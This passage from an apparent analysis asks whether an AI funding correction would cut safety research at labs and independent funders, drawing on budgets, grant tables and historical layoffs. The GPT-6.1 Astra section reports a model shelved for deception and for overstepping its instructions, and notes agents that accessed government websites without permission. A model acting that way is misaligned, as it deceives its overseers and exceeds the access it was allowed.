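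These sources are mostly anonymous, and OpenAI has not published figures that would settle the question. But Leike wrote publicly when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The team therefore very likely got much less compute than it expected.

How much less OpenAI owed it is harder to say. One person told Fortune that OpenAI had never made clear whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, according to Quartz. And because it covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured, the promised amount would shrink as a share of the total as OpenAI bought more. You estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute has been growing about threefold a year. If its compute grew at that rate from 100 units in the first year, then a fully kept promise would have given the team these shares:

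| Year | OpenAI's compute | If the team got 20 units a year | If the team got 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

On the less generous reading of the promise, the reported 1% to 2% may have come close to meeting it, especially if OpenAI's compute was already growing fast in the first year. But the public heard "20%", and OpenAI did little to correct that impression.

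This is only one case, but it is discouraging because OpenAI was expanding quickly at the time. The safety team went short of chips because the company used them for other work, not because it lacked money. Epoch AI found that final training runs use only a small part of OpenAI's research compute, and that a leading lab has to spend heavily on experiments to find out which ideas work. Safety researchers therefore compete for chips with many other researchers, each of whom can probably argue that their own need is urgent.

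There is some evidence that a lab loses little by promising safety research a share of its compute in advance. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Among the fixed shares Gan tested, the lab lost little by committing to one before knowing how well safety research would work, unless the safety work also made AI more capable, as a lot of it does. A promise would be easier to enforce if it gave a yearly amount, defined safety research and let an auditor check, but OpenAI's apparently did none of these.

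Anthropic has made a legal commitment to safety instead of a numerical one. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". This duty gives its directors legal protection to spend on safety when doing so lowers profits, but it doesn't set a minimum for that spending.

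### What a lab can cut within a quarter

| Cost | How quickly a lab can cut it | Link to releasing a product |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for safety research | Days | Weak |
| Safety researchers | At once by not hiring, or about a quarter through layoffs | Weak, except for those who also test models |
| Access for outside evaluators | Weeks, unless a law or contract requires it | Strong for tests before release, weaker for general oversight |
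| Testing before release | Only by testing less or delaying the model | Strong |
| Screening customers' requests | Only by screening less | Strong, and the cost grows with use |
| Security | Some new projects within weeks, but little of the basic protection | Strong |

Compute for safety research is the easiest to cut because nobody loses a job and no customer will notice. A lab with take-or-pay contracts has to pay for the chips either way, but it can use them to serve customers instead, or rent fewer chips elsewhere. If Anthropic had stopped all its safety research in the third quarter, it could have cut its $5 billion bill for short-term compute by roughly 4% to 8%.

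Cutting safety research would cover little of the shortfall for a lab in serious trouble. The lab in the earlier example spent $90 billion a year and lost $18 billion of outside money in the worst case. If 3% of its budget went to safety research, eliminating that research would save $2.7 billion, or 15% of the money it had lost.

Costs tied to a release are harder to avoid because the lab needs the product's revenue. Business customers want to know that a model won't leak their data, and EU law requires companies to test the most capable models and protect them against theft. Screening filters also use more compute as sales grow. In Larsen and Dean's example, the filters use about a fifth as much compute as serving customers does, so shifting compute from research to customers raises the filters' share of all compute from 4% to 11%.

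Labs still have a lot of choice about how carefully to test a model before release. A lab can release a model sooner by running a two-week audit instead of a six-week one. Research on problems that models don't yet have is even less protected from cuts, because a lab can release its next product without it.

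## Would labs cut safety work if funding shrank?

If a correction caused a serious funding contraction, making outside money scarcer or more expensive for AI companies, labs would probably cut long-term safety research at least as deeply as their other flexible costs. They would mostly keep the testing, monitoring and security they need to sell a model. No frontier lab has been through a deep contraction yet, so this prediction is based on how other companies have treated their researchers and safety staff, and on what OpenAI did in 2026.

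### Reasons to expect cuts

Research that takes three years to produce results doesn't help a lab that may run out of money in one. A study of how future models might deceive the people overseeing them brings in no revenue next quarter, and if it succeeds, rival labs can use the published findings. Managers can postpone such work while sincerely intending to resume it when funding recovers.

Take-or-pay contracts would add to the pressure on safety spending if funding shrank, because labs would still have to pay for the compute they had committed to buy. All the savings would have to come from the rest of the budget, which includes most safety researchers and their experiments.

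Safety experiments also need the same chips as everyone else. In September 2026 OpenAI was so short of capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Every chip running a safety experiment that month could have served a paying customer instead.

Monitoring uses a lot of compute too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers (inference means running a model rather than training it). *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company won't bill customers for this. If funding shrank, a lab would be tempted to switch such a system off, because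 that would free about a sixth of the chips involved (20 out of every 120).

### Reasons to expect protection

Business customers, and any insurers that cover their losses, will still demand reliable models during a slump. Their demands protect the safety work they can see, such as testing and security.

The EU's AI Act requires labs to test and secure their models and report serious incidents, even when funding falls. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a lab with $60 billion of revenue could owe $1.8 billion. But the Act doesn't require anyone to research problems that models don't have yet.

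A slump could even make some safety research easier. If customers leave, a lab with take-or-pay contracts is still paying for the idle chips, and it can give them to researchers at almost no extra cost. If the lab also delays its next product, engineers who would have worked on it have time for other work.

OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August 2026 and used the time to strengthen its research systems and attack them in search of weaknesses. Many projects then had to wait until OpenAI could move them to more secure computing environments, and OpenAI says it gave priority to safety and alignment work. The company wasn't trying to save money, but by its own account this is an example of a lab putting safety research first when a resource was scarce.

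Idle chips are much less useful if the lab has laid off the people who would have used them. AI agents could do some of the work instead, at least on problems with a clear score.

### Which reasons apply in which correction

The effect on safety work depends on whether a lab is short of money or short of chips. This table applies the arguments above to the four earlier corrections, using the same estimates of how much outside money a lab would lose. The last column is a judgement.

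| Correction | Fall in outside money | Main reasons to cut | Main protection | Likely effect on safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares fall | 30% | Chips stay busy, and there is less money for hiring | Growing sales to demanding customers, EU law | Slower hiring, and a smaller share of compute |
| Credit closes to neoclouds and developers | 20% | Chips become scarce | Customers, EU law, enough money for salaries | Staff stay but run fewer experiments |
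| Another major lab fails | 60% | All of them | EU law, and customers worried about reliability | Deep cuts to staff and compute within months |
| Chip rents collapse | 40% | Little cash and expensive fixed contracts | Idle chips, slower product work | Fewer staff, with plenty of compute for those who remain |

If share prices fall while revenue grows, a lab has no idle chips to offer its researchers. Staff paid partly in shares may also want more cash to stay.

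After a rival fails, a surviving lab may be short of both cash and chips, because investors are frightened while new users are arriving. Safety research is least protected in this case.

A collapse in chip rental prices could help or hurt safety research, depending on the cause. If prices fall only because there are too many chips, safety researchers may be better off, as long as their lab isn't locked into contracts at the old prices. If prices fall because demand for AI has dropped, the lab will have spare chips but may not be able to pay the researchers.

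### Research spending in recessions

Economists have long debated whether companies should do more research in a recession. The case for it is that a company gives up less by moving people from production to research when sales are poor. The argument for idle chips uses the same reasoning, but the data on it are discouraging.

Barlevy (2005), in *Why Don't Recessions Encourage More R&D Spending?*, examined research and development that private US companies both funded and carried out from 1954 to 2002. In almost every recession, growth slowed in their inflation-adjusted R&D spending, the number of scientists and engineers they employed, or both. The exception was the early 1980s, when spending kept growing at its earlier rate. *On the Cyclicality of R&D*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, lists several other studies that found research spending rising and falling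 with the economy in the United States and the other G7 countries.

A lab with a lot of cash might still cut research in a recession. To test whether research slows in recessions because companies can't borrow, Barlevy looked separately at listed companies with at least $50 million in cash and at those with a net worth of at least $150 million. Each group made up roughly the richest third of the sample. Their research growth dipped even more clearly in recessions than other companies' did, and it fell in the early 1980s too.

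Barlevy (2007) argued in *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development* that companies probably concentrate research in booms more than is good for society. Barlevy reasoned that a company profits from a new idea only until its rivals learn from it, so it prefers to develop and launch ideas in a boom, when those few profitable years are worth the most. By contrast, work that rivals can't copy, such as retraining staff or reorganising a factory, tends to increase in recessions.

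A lab that secures its own systems keeps most of the benefit, whereas a published method for detecting deception helps every lab. By Barlevy's reasoning, the published research is more likely to be cut in a slump.

Credit appears to matter more in French data. *Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment* (Berman, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) followed 13,000 French firms from 1994 to 2004. Firms that could borrow easily tended to favour research in bad times, while firms that had trouble borrowing did the opposite. The difference appeared only in industries that depend heavily on outside money or own few physical assets. The constrained firms cut research sharply in downturns and did not increase it as much in upturns, so a short slump could do lasting damage.

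The US and French results conflict less than they appear to. Barlevy measured how fast research spending grew, while the French study mainly looked at research's share of a firm's investment. In a recession, companies often cut spending on buildings and machines more than spending on research, so research spending can fall while its share rises. Crouzet and Eberly (2026), in a draft paper, also find that research spending follows the economy much less closely than spending on equipment and buildings, possibly because uncertainty makes companies want to experiment more.

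OpenAI resembles the vulnerable French firms because it relies heavily on outside money and rents much of its compute. Anthropic has so much cash after its listing that it is unlikely to have trouble borrowing soon, and Google DeepMind has a rich parent company. The French results suggest that these two labs would be less vulnerable, but Barlevy's findings on rich companies are a reason not to assume so.

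None of these studies separated safety research from other research. Most of the research they counted was meant to produce something to sell, so safety research that isn't tied to a product could well be cut more.

### Bell Labs after 2001

When money ran out at Lucent, which owned the research organization Bell Labs, the company cut research and development roughly in line with its revenue. R&D spending fell 58%, from about $3.5 billion in fiscal 2001 to $1.5 billion in fiscal 2003, while revenue fell 60%. R&D therefore stayed at about 17% of revenue.

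Most of this money went to developing equipment to sell, and long-term science eventually fared worse. In 2008, under its new French owner, Bell Labs stopped basic research in physics. *Nature* reported that four scientists were left in the department.

Lucent therefore seems to have cut research roughly in proportion at first, and the work furthest from any product disappeared later. The crash was only part of the cause, because Bell Labs had grown up inside AT&T's telephone monopoly, which could easily afford basic science but had ended long before 2001. An AI lab's safety research is also closer to its products than basic physics was to Lucent's.

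### Trust and safety layoffs in 2022 and 2023

Trust and safety teams write and enforce a platform's rules against abuse, fraud and other harmful behaviour. They are a closer comparison than physicists because they also exist to prevent harm. Technology companies cut many of these teams in 2022 and 2023.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 with the help of about $13 billion of debt, and laid off about half its employees within days. Yoel Roth, then its head of trust and safety, said his department had lost only about 15% of its staff. Deeper cuts followed. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, later obtained figures from the company, by then called X:

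| Trust and safety staff at X | October 2022 | May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators employed by contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Moderators employed by X | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |

By Musk's account, X lost about 80% of its whole workforce, roughly the same share as it lost of its safety engineers. The company kept most of the people who removed harmful posts and lost most of those who built better tools for removing them. An AI lab that made similar cuts would keep screening customers' requests but cut the research that would improve the screening.

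Musk also wanted looser moderation, so it is hard to tell how much of this was about money. Microsoft had no such reason, and it was very profitable. In March 2023, while it was investing billions in OpenAI, it laid off the remaining members of its ethics and society team as part of 10,000 job cuts. The team had advised product designers on the risks of AI but had little power over products. According to the newsletter Platformer, it had about 30 people at its peak in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules, and said that more people across its product teams were working on the subject.

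Meta, by contrast, reported 40,000 safety and security staff in January 2024, about as many as in 2021, although it had announced some 21,000 layoffs in between. Many of these staff worked for contractors, so the layoff figure wouldn't have included them. But Meta's reported total spending on this work also rose, from $13 billion to over $20 billion. Regulators and advertisers were watching its moderation closely, which probably helped sustain the work.

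### GPT-6.1 Astra

The evidence so far comes from companies that were mostly trying to spend less. In September 2026, OpenAI instead faced a choice between its safety standards and a nearly finished product.

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October. OpenAI expected it to improve greatly on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would hold the model back. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before, according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

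Money was plentiful at the time. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had said earlier that month that the company had a very solid balance sheet and a lot of cash (财联社, *OpenAI首席财务官安抚市场*, 2026). OpenAI could also afford to delay selling shares to the public. *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026) reported that the company had ruled out a 2026 listing because of concerns about AI safety.

Shelving GPT-6.1 probably cost OpenAI some revenue, though it is hard to say how much. OpenAI ended November with $50 billion of annualized revenue, about the same as two months earlier and 20% less than it had hoped, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. If the decision had caused the whole shortfall, it would have cost OpenAI about $12.5 billion a year, or $1 billion a month.

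Insiders instead blamed the poor reception of the next model, GPT-6.2. But OpenAI didn't release GPT-6.2 until 17 November, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), so its reception can't explain why revenue was flat in October. The missing October release and competition from Anthropic may each explain part of that. The missing release therefore probably cost OpenAI something, but well below $1 billion a month.

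OpenAI also had selfish reasons to hold the model back. It had recently disclosed that some of its agents had accessed government websites without permission, and its president was due at a White House meeting on AI the next day. Releasing a deceptive model could have driven away customers and led to stricter regulation. Friar had said that even if development had to slow down, OpenAI would choose its next steps based on strong returns. Holding the model back may have served both profit and safety, at least over a year or two.

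OpenAI now has much less room for such decisions. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, 80% more than it predicted at the start of the year. It has lowered the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and had raised only about $11 billion by 6 November. It is also preparing to go public in the first half of 2027.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, still describes containment, monitoring and alignment testing from training through to release. A better test of OpenAI's commitment to these safeguards will come if another important model falls short in 2027, when a delay could threaten the listing as well as the next quarter's sales.

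### A budget with half the outside money

The lab from the earlier example spends $90 billion a year, of which $60 billion comes from users and $30 billion from outside funding. If outside funding halves and revenue stays the same, the lab has to cut its spending by $15 billion. OpenAI is in a weaker position than this lab because it needs more outside money and has less revenue.

Suppose a lab has $90 billion of costs this year (all numbers here are invented). It can't avoid $50 billion of them, mostly take-or-pay contracts, but it can cut the other $40 billion, which includes $2.7 billion of safety research. The lab has no savings to draw on, and taking chips away from its researchers lets it rent fewer short-term chips elsewhere.

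| Rule | Safety research after the cut | Cut to safety research | Cut to other flexible costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut safety in proportion | $1.7bn | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Cut safety first | $0 | 100% | 33% |
| Cut safety last | $2.7bn | 0% | 40% |

The lab's total spending falls by only 17%, but its compute contracts are fixed, so even a proportional cut to everything else reduces safety research by more than a third. The more compute a lab has promised to buy, the more its other costs have to shrink.

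Cutting safety research first would hardly help a lab's other teams, which would still lose a third of their funding. Protecting it completely would cost those teams about $1 billion more than a proportional cut would. A lab that wanted to keep its safety research could therefore do so even in a year this bad.

However, a chief executive who tells every team to cut spending by 40% will get complaints from all of them, and may not want to exempt the safety team. At X, safety engineers fared no better than other staff, and Microsoft eliminated its small team. In this example, a cut of 35% to 60% to long-term safety research seems most likely, with much smaller cuts to testing, screening and security. That range is a judgement, and a lab whose leaders cared strongly about safety could cut much less.

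The lab could also keep more of its research by giving researchers chips that customers no longer need. But the example assumes that revenue holds up, so it would have few such chips.

### Would promises or disclosure change this?

It depends on what the lab promised. Suppose the lab had spent $45 billion on all its research, so that the $2.7 billion for safety was 6% of research and 3% of total spending. If the whole $15 billion saving came out of research, the lab could keep each of these promises to the letter:

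| Promise | Minimum safety research after the cut | Largest cut the promise allows |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 100% |
| 6% of research spending | $1.8bn | 33% |
| 3% of total spending | $2.25bn | 17% |
| $2.7bn a year | $2.7bn | 0% |

Promising safety work a share of research compute protects it poorly in a slump, because a lab short of money is likely to move chips from research to serving customers, which would shrink safety's share too. A fixed amount of compute holds up better, but it matters less as the lab grows. A lab could promise whichever is larger, which would work in both good years and bad ones. Any of these promises would need a clear definition of safety research, which OpenAI's 20% pledge apparently lacked.

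Some promises depend on a model's abilities, not on money. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI won't release a model with certain dangerous abilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For the most dangerous level, the framework also requires safeguards during development. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level in cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed work on the model, as the framework required.

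This kind of rule doesn't weaken automatically when a budget shrinks, and here it did slow the company down. But OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of the internal group that oversees the framework, subject to oversight by a board committee, and the company can rewrite the framework. The rule also protects only the safeguards that a particular model needs, so OpenAI could follow it and still end all its longer-term research.

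Such cuts would be harder to hide if labs published audited figures every quarter, because staff, regulators and customers could see safety research shrinking faster than the rest of the budget. Ending its safety research would save the example lab only 4.5% of its revenue, and it could easily lose more than that if the cuts alarmed large customers.

Many customers might not react, since someone who buys a coding assistant cares mostly about whether it works. Shareholders could even press for less safety spending, asking why a lab that is losing money spends billions on research with no product. Disclosure would probably be most effective through a lab's employees, some of whom would leave if they saw safety losing out, and through regulators, who could ask for an explanation.

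Investors and suppliers could write a minimum level of safety spending into their contracts, as they already do with delivery milestones and revenue targets. But a lender to a troubled borrower mostly wants to be repaid. Lucent held back a notice to Winstar so that someone else would put money in first, and a lender would have similar reasons to waive a safety clause.

The most reliable protection would be to pay in advance. While money is plentiful, a lab could put several years of safety funding into an independent trust, or prepay for compute that only safety researchers may use. Anthropic could afford this easily. On the highest of the earlier estimates, its safety research uses about $416 million of compute a quarter, so two years would cost about $3.3 billion. That is a little over 1% of its cash and short-term investments in September plus the proceeds of its listing. The money would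 have to leave the lab's control completely, or managers could take it back in an emergency and creditors could claim it in a bankruptcy.

A trust like this could keep paying for researchers and chips after the lab had cut everything else. But the researchers would still need the lab's permission to study its unreleased models, and a lab under pressure to release one might not want to give it.

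## What would happen to safety work funded from outside the labs?

If labs cut their safety research, independent organisations could hire some of the researchers and continue some of the work. These organisations include non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research, university groups and government institutes. But much of their money comes from people who got rich from technology shares, including shares in the labs themselves, so a correction could reduce their funding at the same time as the labs' own safety spending.

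### Who pays in 2026

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform for small grants, lists how much the main funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and how much they are expected to give in 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses. The last column of this table is a judgement of how much of its assets each funder would lose if AI share prices halved.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money | Fall in assets if AI shares halve |
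|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Mostly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | 30% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Shares in OpenAI | 50% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Wealthy donors it advises | 30% |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Its own funds, some of them invested in companies | 40% |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100m | Over a dozen donors, none from major AI companies | 20% |
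| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz | 40% |
| Seven smaller funders | $32m | $138m | Mixed | 30% |
| Total | $566m | $1.85bn | | 33% |

The 2026 total is probably too high. Some donations appear in two rows, and Coefficient's $1 billion is planned spending on catastrophic risks in general, not only those from AI. By November, Coefficient's public database showed $287 million of grants for the year from the two funds that Manifund counts. Manifund found at least $240 million in grants missing from the database, including $160 million for an organisation called Resolution.

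Even so, funding has grown so quickly that if grants fell by a third, in line with the assets behind them, the total would still be about $1.24 billion, more than twice the 2025 figure. But organisations that had hired people based on the 2026 budgets would face a shortfall.

Coefficient provides more than half of the total. If it cut its grants by 30%, everyone else would have to give 35% more to make up for it. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round this year.

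Coefficient began as a way to give away Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Facebook's parent, Meta, now spends so heavily on AI that its shares would almost certainly fall in a correction. Moskovitz and his wife, Tuna, also invested early in Anthropic. They moved that stake to a non-profit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The transfer removes a conflict of interest, but the stake will lose just as much if Anthropic's shares fall.

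Several other funders also have ties to Anthropic. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led its first large funding round in 2021. Anthropic's announcement of that round also listed Moskovitz, Macroscopic (under an earlier name) and Eric Schmidt as investors. Schmidt's foundation, Schmidt Sciences, is one of the seven smaller funders. It is mostly unclear how much of their stakes these investors still own.

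An organisation with several funders can therefore be less diversified than it looks. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research group's main supporters. Having several funders protects FAR.AI if one of them changes its priorities, but protects it less if Anthropic's shares collapse.

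### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit whose board controls OpenAI. It had about $167 billion of assets at the end of 2025, more than any other US charity, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times. These assets were all equity in OpenAI or rights to more of its shares.

The OpenAI Foundation's assets are more closely tied to one lab than any other funder's, but its grants are tiny compared with those assets. If OpenAI lost 90% of its value, the foundation would still have $16.7 billion, enough to pay for $250 million of AI safety grants a year for 67 years.

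The OpenAI Foundation would struggle to find cash. It started 2025 with only about $14 million on hand, and OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock exchange. By late September 2026 it had approved over $750 million of grants across all its programmes but paid out just under $200 million, according to a report that Manifund cites. If it needed to sell shares in a slump, it would be approaching the same investors that OpenAI was asking for money. A $1 billion sale would equal 5% of the $20 billion OpenAI has been trying to raise, and a board responsible for both the Foundation and OpenAI might prefer to delay the sale.

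OpenAI's foundation could delay its spending without breaking a promise, because its $25 billion commitment has no deadline (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion of that over a year in medical research, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience". AI resilience includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, as well as the safety of models. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million of AI resilience grants, but by November it still hadn't published a list of recipients.

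### Donations of Anthropic shares

Anthropic's founders and employees could eventually give far more than every funder in the table. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources. Anthropic put 846.8 million of its own shares into a Public Benefit Fund. About half of its employees take part in a share donation scheme, in which the company adds one or three shares for each share pledged. The seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but they can legally change their minds.

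TechCrunch estimated the first two sources at $156 billion, based on a price of roughly $95 a share. A few days later, at $87.64 a share, the same shares were worth $144 billion. These figures imply about 1.64 billion shares, so each $10 fall in the price lowers their value by about $16 billion, nearly nine times what all the funders in the table expect to give this year.

Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Many of the donors are also interested in global health or animal welfare, and Anthropic hasn't said when its fund will start paying out. But even a small fraction would matter. If the price halved from $87.64 and 1% of the shares went to AI safety, the field would receive a one-off $720 million, more than the $610 million a year it would lose if the grants in the table fell by a third.

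The damage would therefore depend on when the correction came. Most holders can't sell for up to 180 days after the November listing, and the founders have to wait up to a year. If the shares crashed this winter, the donors would lose much of the money before they could give it away. If the crash came in 2028, many of them might already have sold shares and put the cash in charitable accounts, where it would be safe from a fall in Anthropic's price. US donors often use donor-advised funds, which let them take the tax deduction immediately and choose the charities later. These funds have no annual minimum payout, so the money could stay unspent through the slump.

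### Governments, labs and Nvidia

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, says its budget was about £66 million a year in 2025. That budget doesn't fall automatically with share prices, but a slump would reduce tax revenue, and ministers might decide that AI had been overhyped and needed less attention. They might instead decide it needed more if a lab in financial trouble released something dangerous. Their decision would depend on different things from a donor's, so public money could help make up for a fall in donations.

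Some public programmes also rely on private money. The institute's Alignment Project, which funds outside research, has over £27 million. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, though they haven't published how much each gave. In October 2026 Nvidia promised UK researchers computing power it valued at $250 million over five years, for work on the safety and security of AI agents. If Nvidia fixed the amount in dollars, lower chip rents would get the researchers more compute, but they would still depend on Nvidia to keep giving it away while its own sales were falling.

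In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run a programme called AI Forge, which pays universities to study how to interpret and control AI. Its latest awards are worth about $1.5 million each but last only a year, so if a slump came, researchers would soon have to apply again.

The labs have a poor record of funding outside safety work. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several leading labs set up, started an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. According to Manifund, the fund announced its most recent grants in December 2025 and now appears to be winding down. The labs let it run low during a boom, so they seem unlikely to refill it when money is tight. But the loss would be small, since most independent safety groups get their money elsewhere.

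### The collapse of FTX

Independent AI safety work has lost a major funder before. The Future Fund gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founders. It launched in February 2022 and planned to distribute at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund*.

Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) reported in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* that the fund had made 262 grants and investments by June, worth about $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of these, worth $20 million, or 15% of the money. The grants included $1.5 million for research at Cornell University on the theory of alignment, $5 million for the organisation Ought to build an AI research assistant, and up to $490,000 for a summer course in AI safety.

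At the same 15% share, a fund that gave away $1 billion would have spent $150 million on AI. So most of what the field lost was probably money nobody had promised yet, though some people may have been planning around it.

FTX ran out of money in early November. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November and said they would probably be unable to honour many grants they had committed to, according to Fortune (2022). There seems to be no full public list of the grants FTX had paid, so it is hard to say how much of the $20 million the recipients received.

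Even grantees who had already been paid risked losing the money. In 2023 FTX's new managers, who were trying to recover money for its customers, went to court to get records of $6.5 million that FTX had given the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Other recipients wanted to set their grants aside in case they had to return them.

Help came quickly, and *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, a post by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), links to several of the responses. A small non-profit called Nonlinear announced emergency funding on 13 November, three days after the resignations, and someone set up a job-matching service for affected people eight days later. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had never received their money and from those who might have to return it. It gave $753,162 to help individuals change careers,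 and supported some organisations separately.

But Open Philanthropy had also lost money. Meta's shares fell by nearly two thirds in 2022, which was one reason Open Philanthropy paused most new grants for improving the long-term future, including AI safety grants, according to Longterm Wiki. During the pause, it kept its existing commitments and paid for whatever its main grantees needed to avoid serious disruption. It then ranked nearly all its grants from the previous 18 months, estimated how much it could afford to spend each year for the next 20 to 50 years, and set a higher standard for new grants. The pause ended on 30 January 2023, less than three months after FTX collapsed.

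### How an AI correction would differ

A correction would harm most grantees less than the loss of the Future Fund did. FTX was a fraud, so the Future Fund's money disappeared almost overnight and its grantees faced legal claims. An honest donor whose shares halve in value still has half the money and usually keeps the promises already made.

An AI correction would also affect more funders at once than the FTX collapse did in November 2022. The largest remaining donor was poorer then but could still help. OpenAI released ChatGPT that month and AI labs soon grew enormously, so a researcher who lost a grant had a reasonable chance of finding work at a lab. In a correction, Coefficient, Anthropic's donors and the Survival and Flourishing Fund could all lose money in the same quarter that labs stopped hiring safety researchers.

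Independent funders are also too small to take over much of the labs' work. In the earlier example, a lab lost half its outside money and cut its safety research proportionally, by $1 billion a year. Replacing that money would use four fifths of the $1.24 billion left after a one-third fall in grants, and most existing grantees would lose their funding.

### Why new projects would lose most

Suppose a funder planned to give $1 billion next year and has already promised $400 million of it through multi-year grants. Its assets then fall by 30%, and it cuts its budget to $700 million. If it keeps its promises, it has $300 million left for new grants, half the $600 million it had planned. Open Philanthropy's pause followed the same pattern.

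Organisations that recently received large grants are the best protected. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, has more than $70 million from Coefficient over two years. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, received a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025, which will run out in 2028. Epoch AI lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026 alone. All three could still have trouble if the slump lasted until they needed to renew their grants.

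New organisations would be much more exposed. In September, Coefficient invited founders to propose AI safety organisations, offering from $200,000 to more than $200 million. A funder can shrink or postpone a programme like this without breaking a promise.

Reserves help too, though usually not for long. An organisation that spends $20 million a year and loses half its income can carry on unchanged for 18 months if it has $15 million in the bank. That would have been more than enough in 2022, when Open Philanthropy resumed normal grantmaking within three months, but it might not be enough if AI shares took several years to recover.

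Researchers would probably become cheaper to hire. Labs pay their staff partly in shares, so someone earning $400,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares would see their pay fall to $700,000 if the share price halved. The gap between that job and a non-profit offering $300,000 would shrink from $700,000 to $400,000, and people who had been laid off would have fewer alternatives. If new hires cost 25% less, a funder with a third less money could still hire about 89% as many people. Existing staff rarely accept pay cuts, so the real saving would be smaller.

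Given these protections, a halving of AI share prices would probably reduce outside funding by 20% to 35% over the first two years, and new grants by about half. This estimate is a judgement, and it assumes that governments roughly maintain their budgets and that little of Anthropic's promised money has arrived.

### Would the money still be needed?

The post *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* argues that donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, hold the wrong investments. It argues that they will need money most if advanced AI goes badly, which is also when AI shares are likely to collapse. It acknowledges the counterargument that a fall in AI shares would more likely mean AI had mattered less than expected.

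Which side is right depends on why the shares fall. If models stop improving, researchers have more time, so a smaller yearly budget might be enough. But if lenders cut off neoclouds or a lab goes bankrupt, existing models remain just as capable, and the surviving labs may spend less on safety while independent researchers have less money to check their work.

Donors can reduce this risk by selling some of their AI shares early. A donor who sells $1 billion worth gives up $1 billion of gains if the price doubles, but has $500 million more to give if it halves. Someone who expects safety work to be most urgent if the boom continues might reasonably keep the shares. A donor who has already promised several years of grants has good reason to hold at least enough cash to cover them.

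## Would a correction leave fewer, larger AI companies?

A correction would probably leave fewer neoclouds and small labs, and the biggest cloud companies would own more of the equipment. The outcome for the leading labs is less clear. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab have wealthy parent companies, Anthropic has a lot of cash, and xAI depends on SpaceX. OpenAI could run out of money in about two years without new funding.

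### Neoclouds that lose their chips

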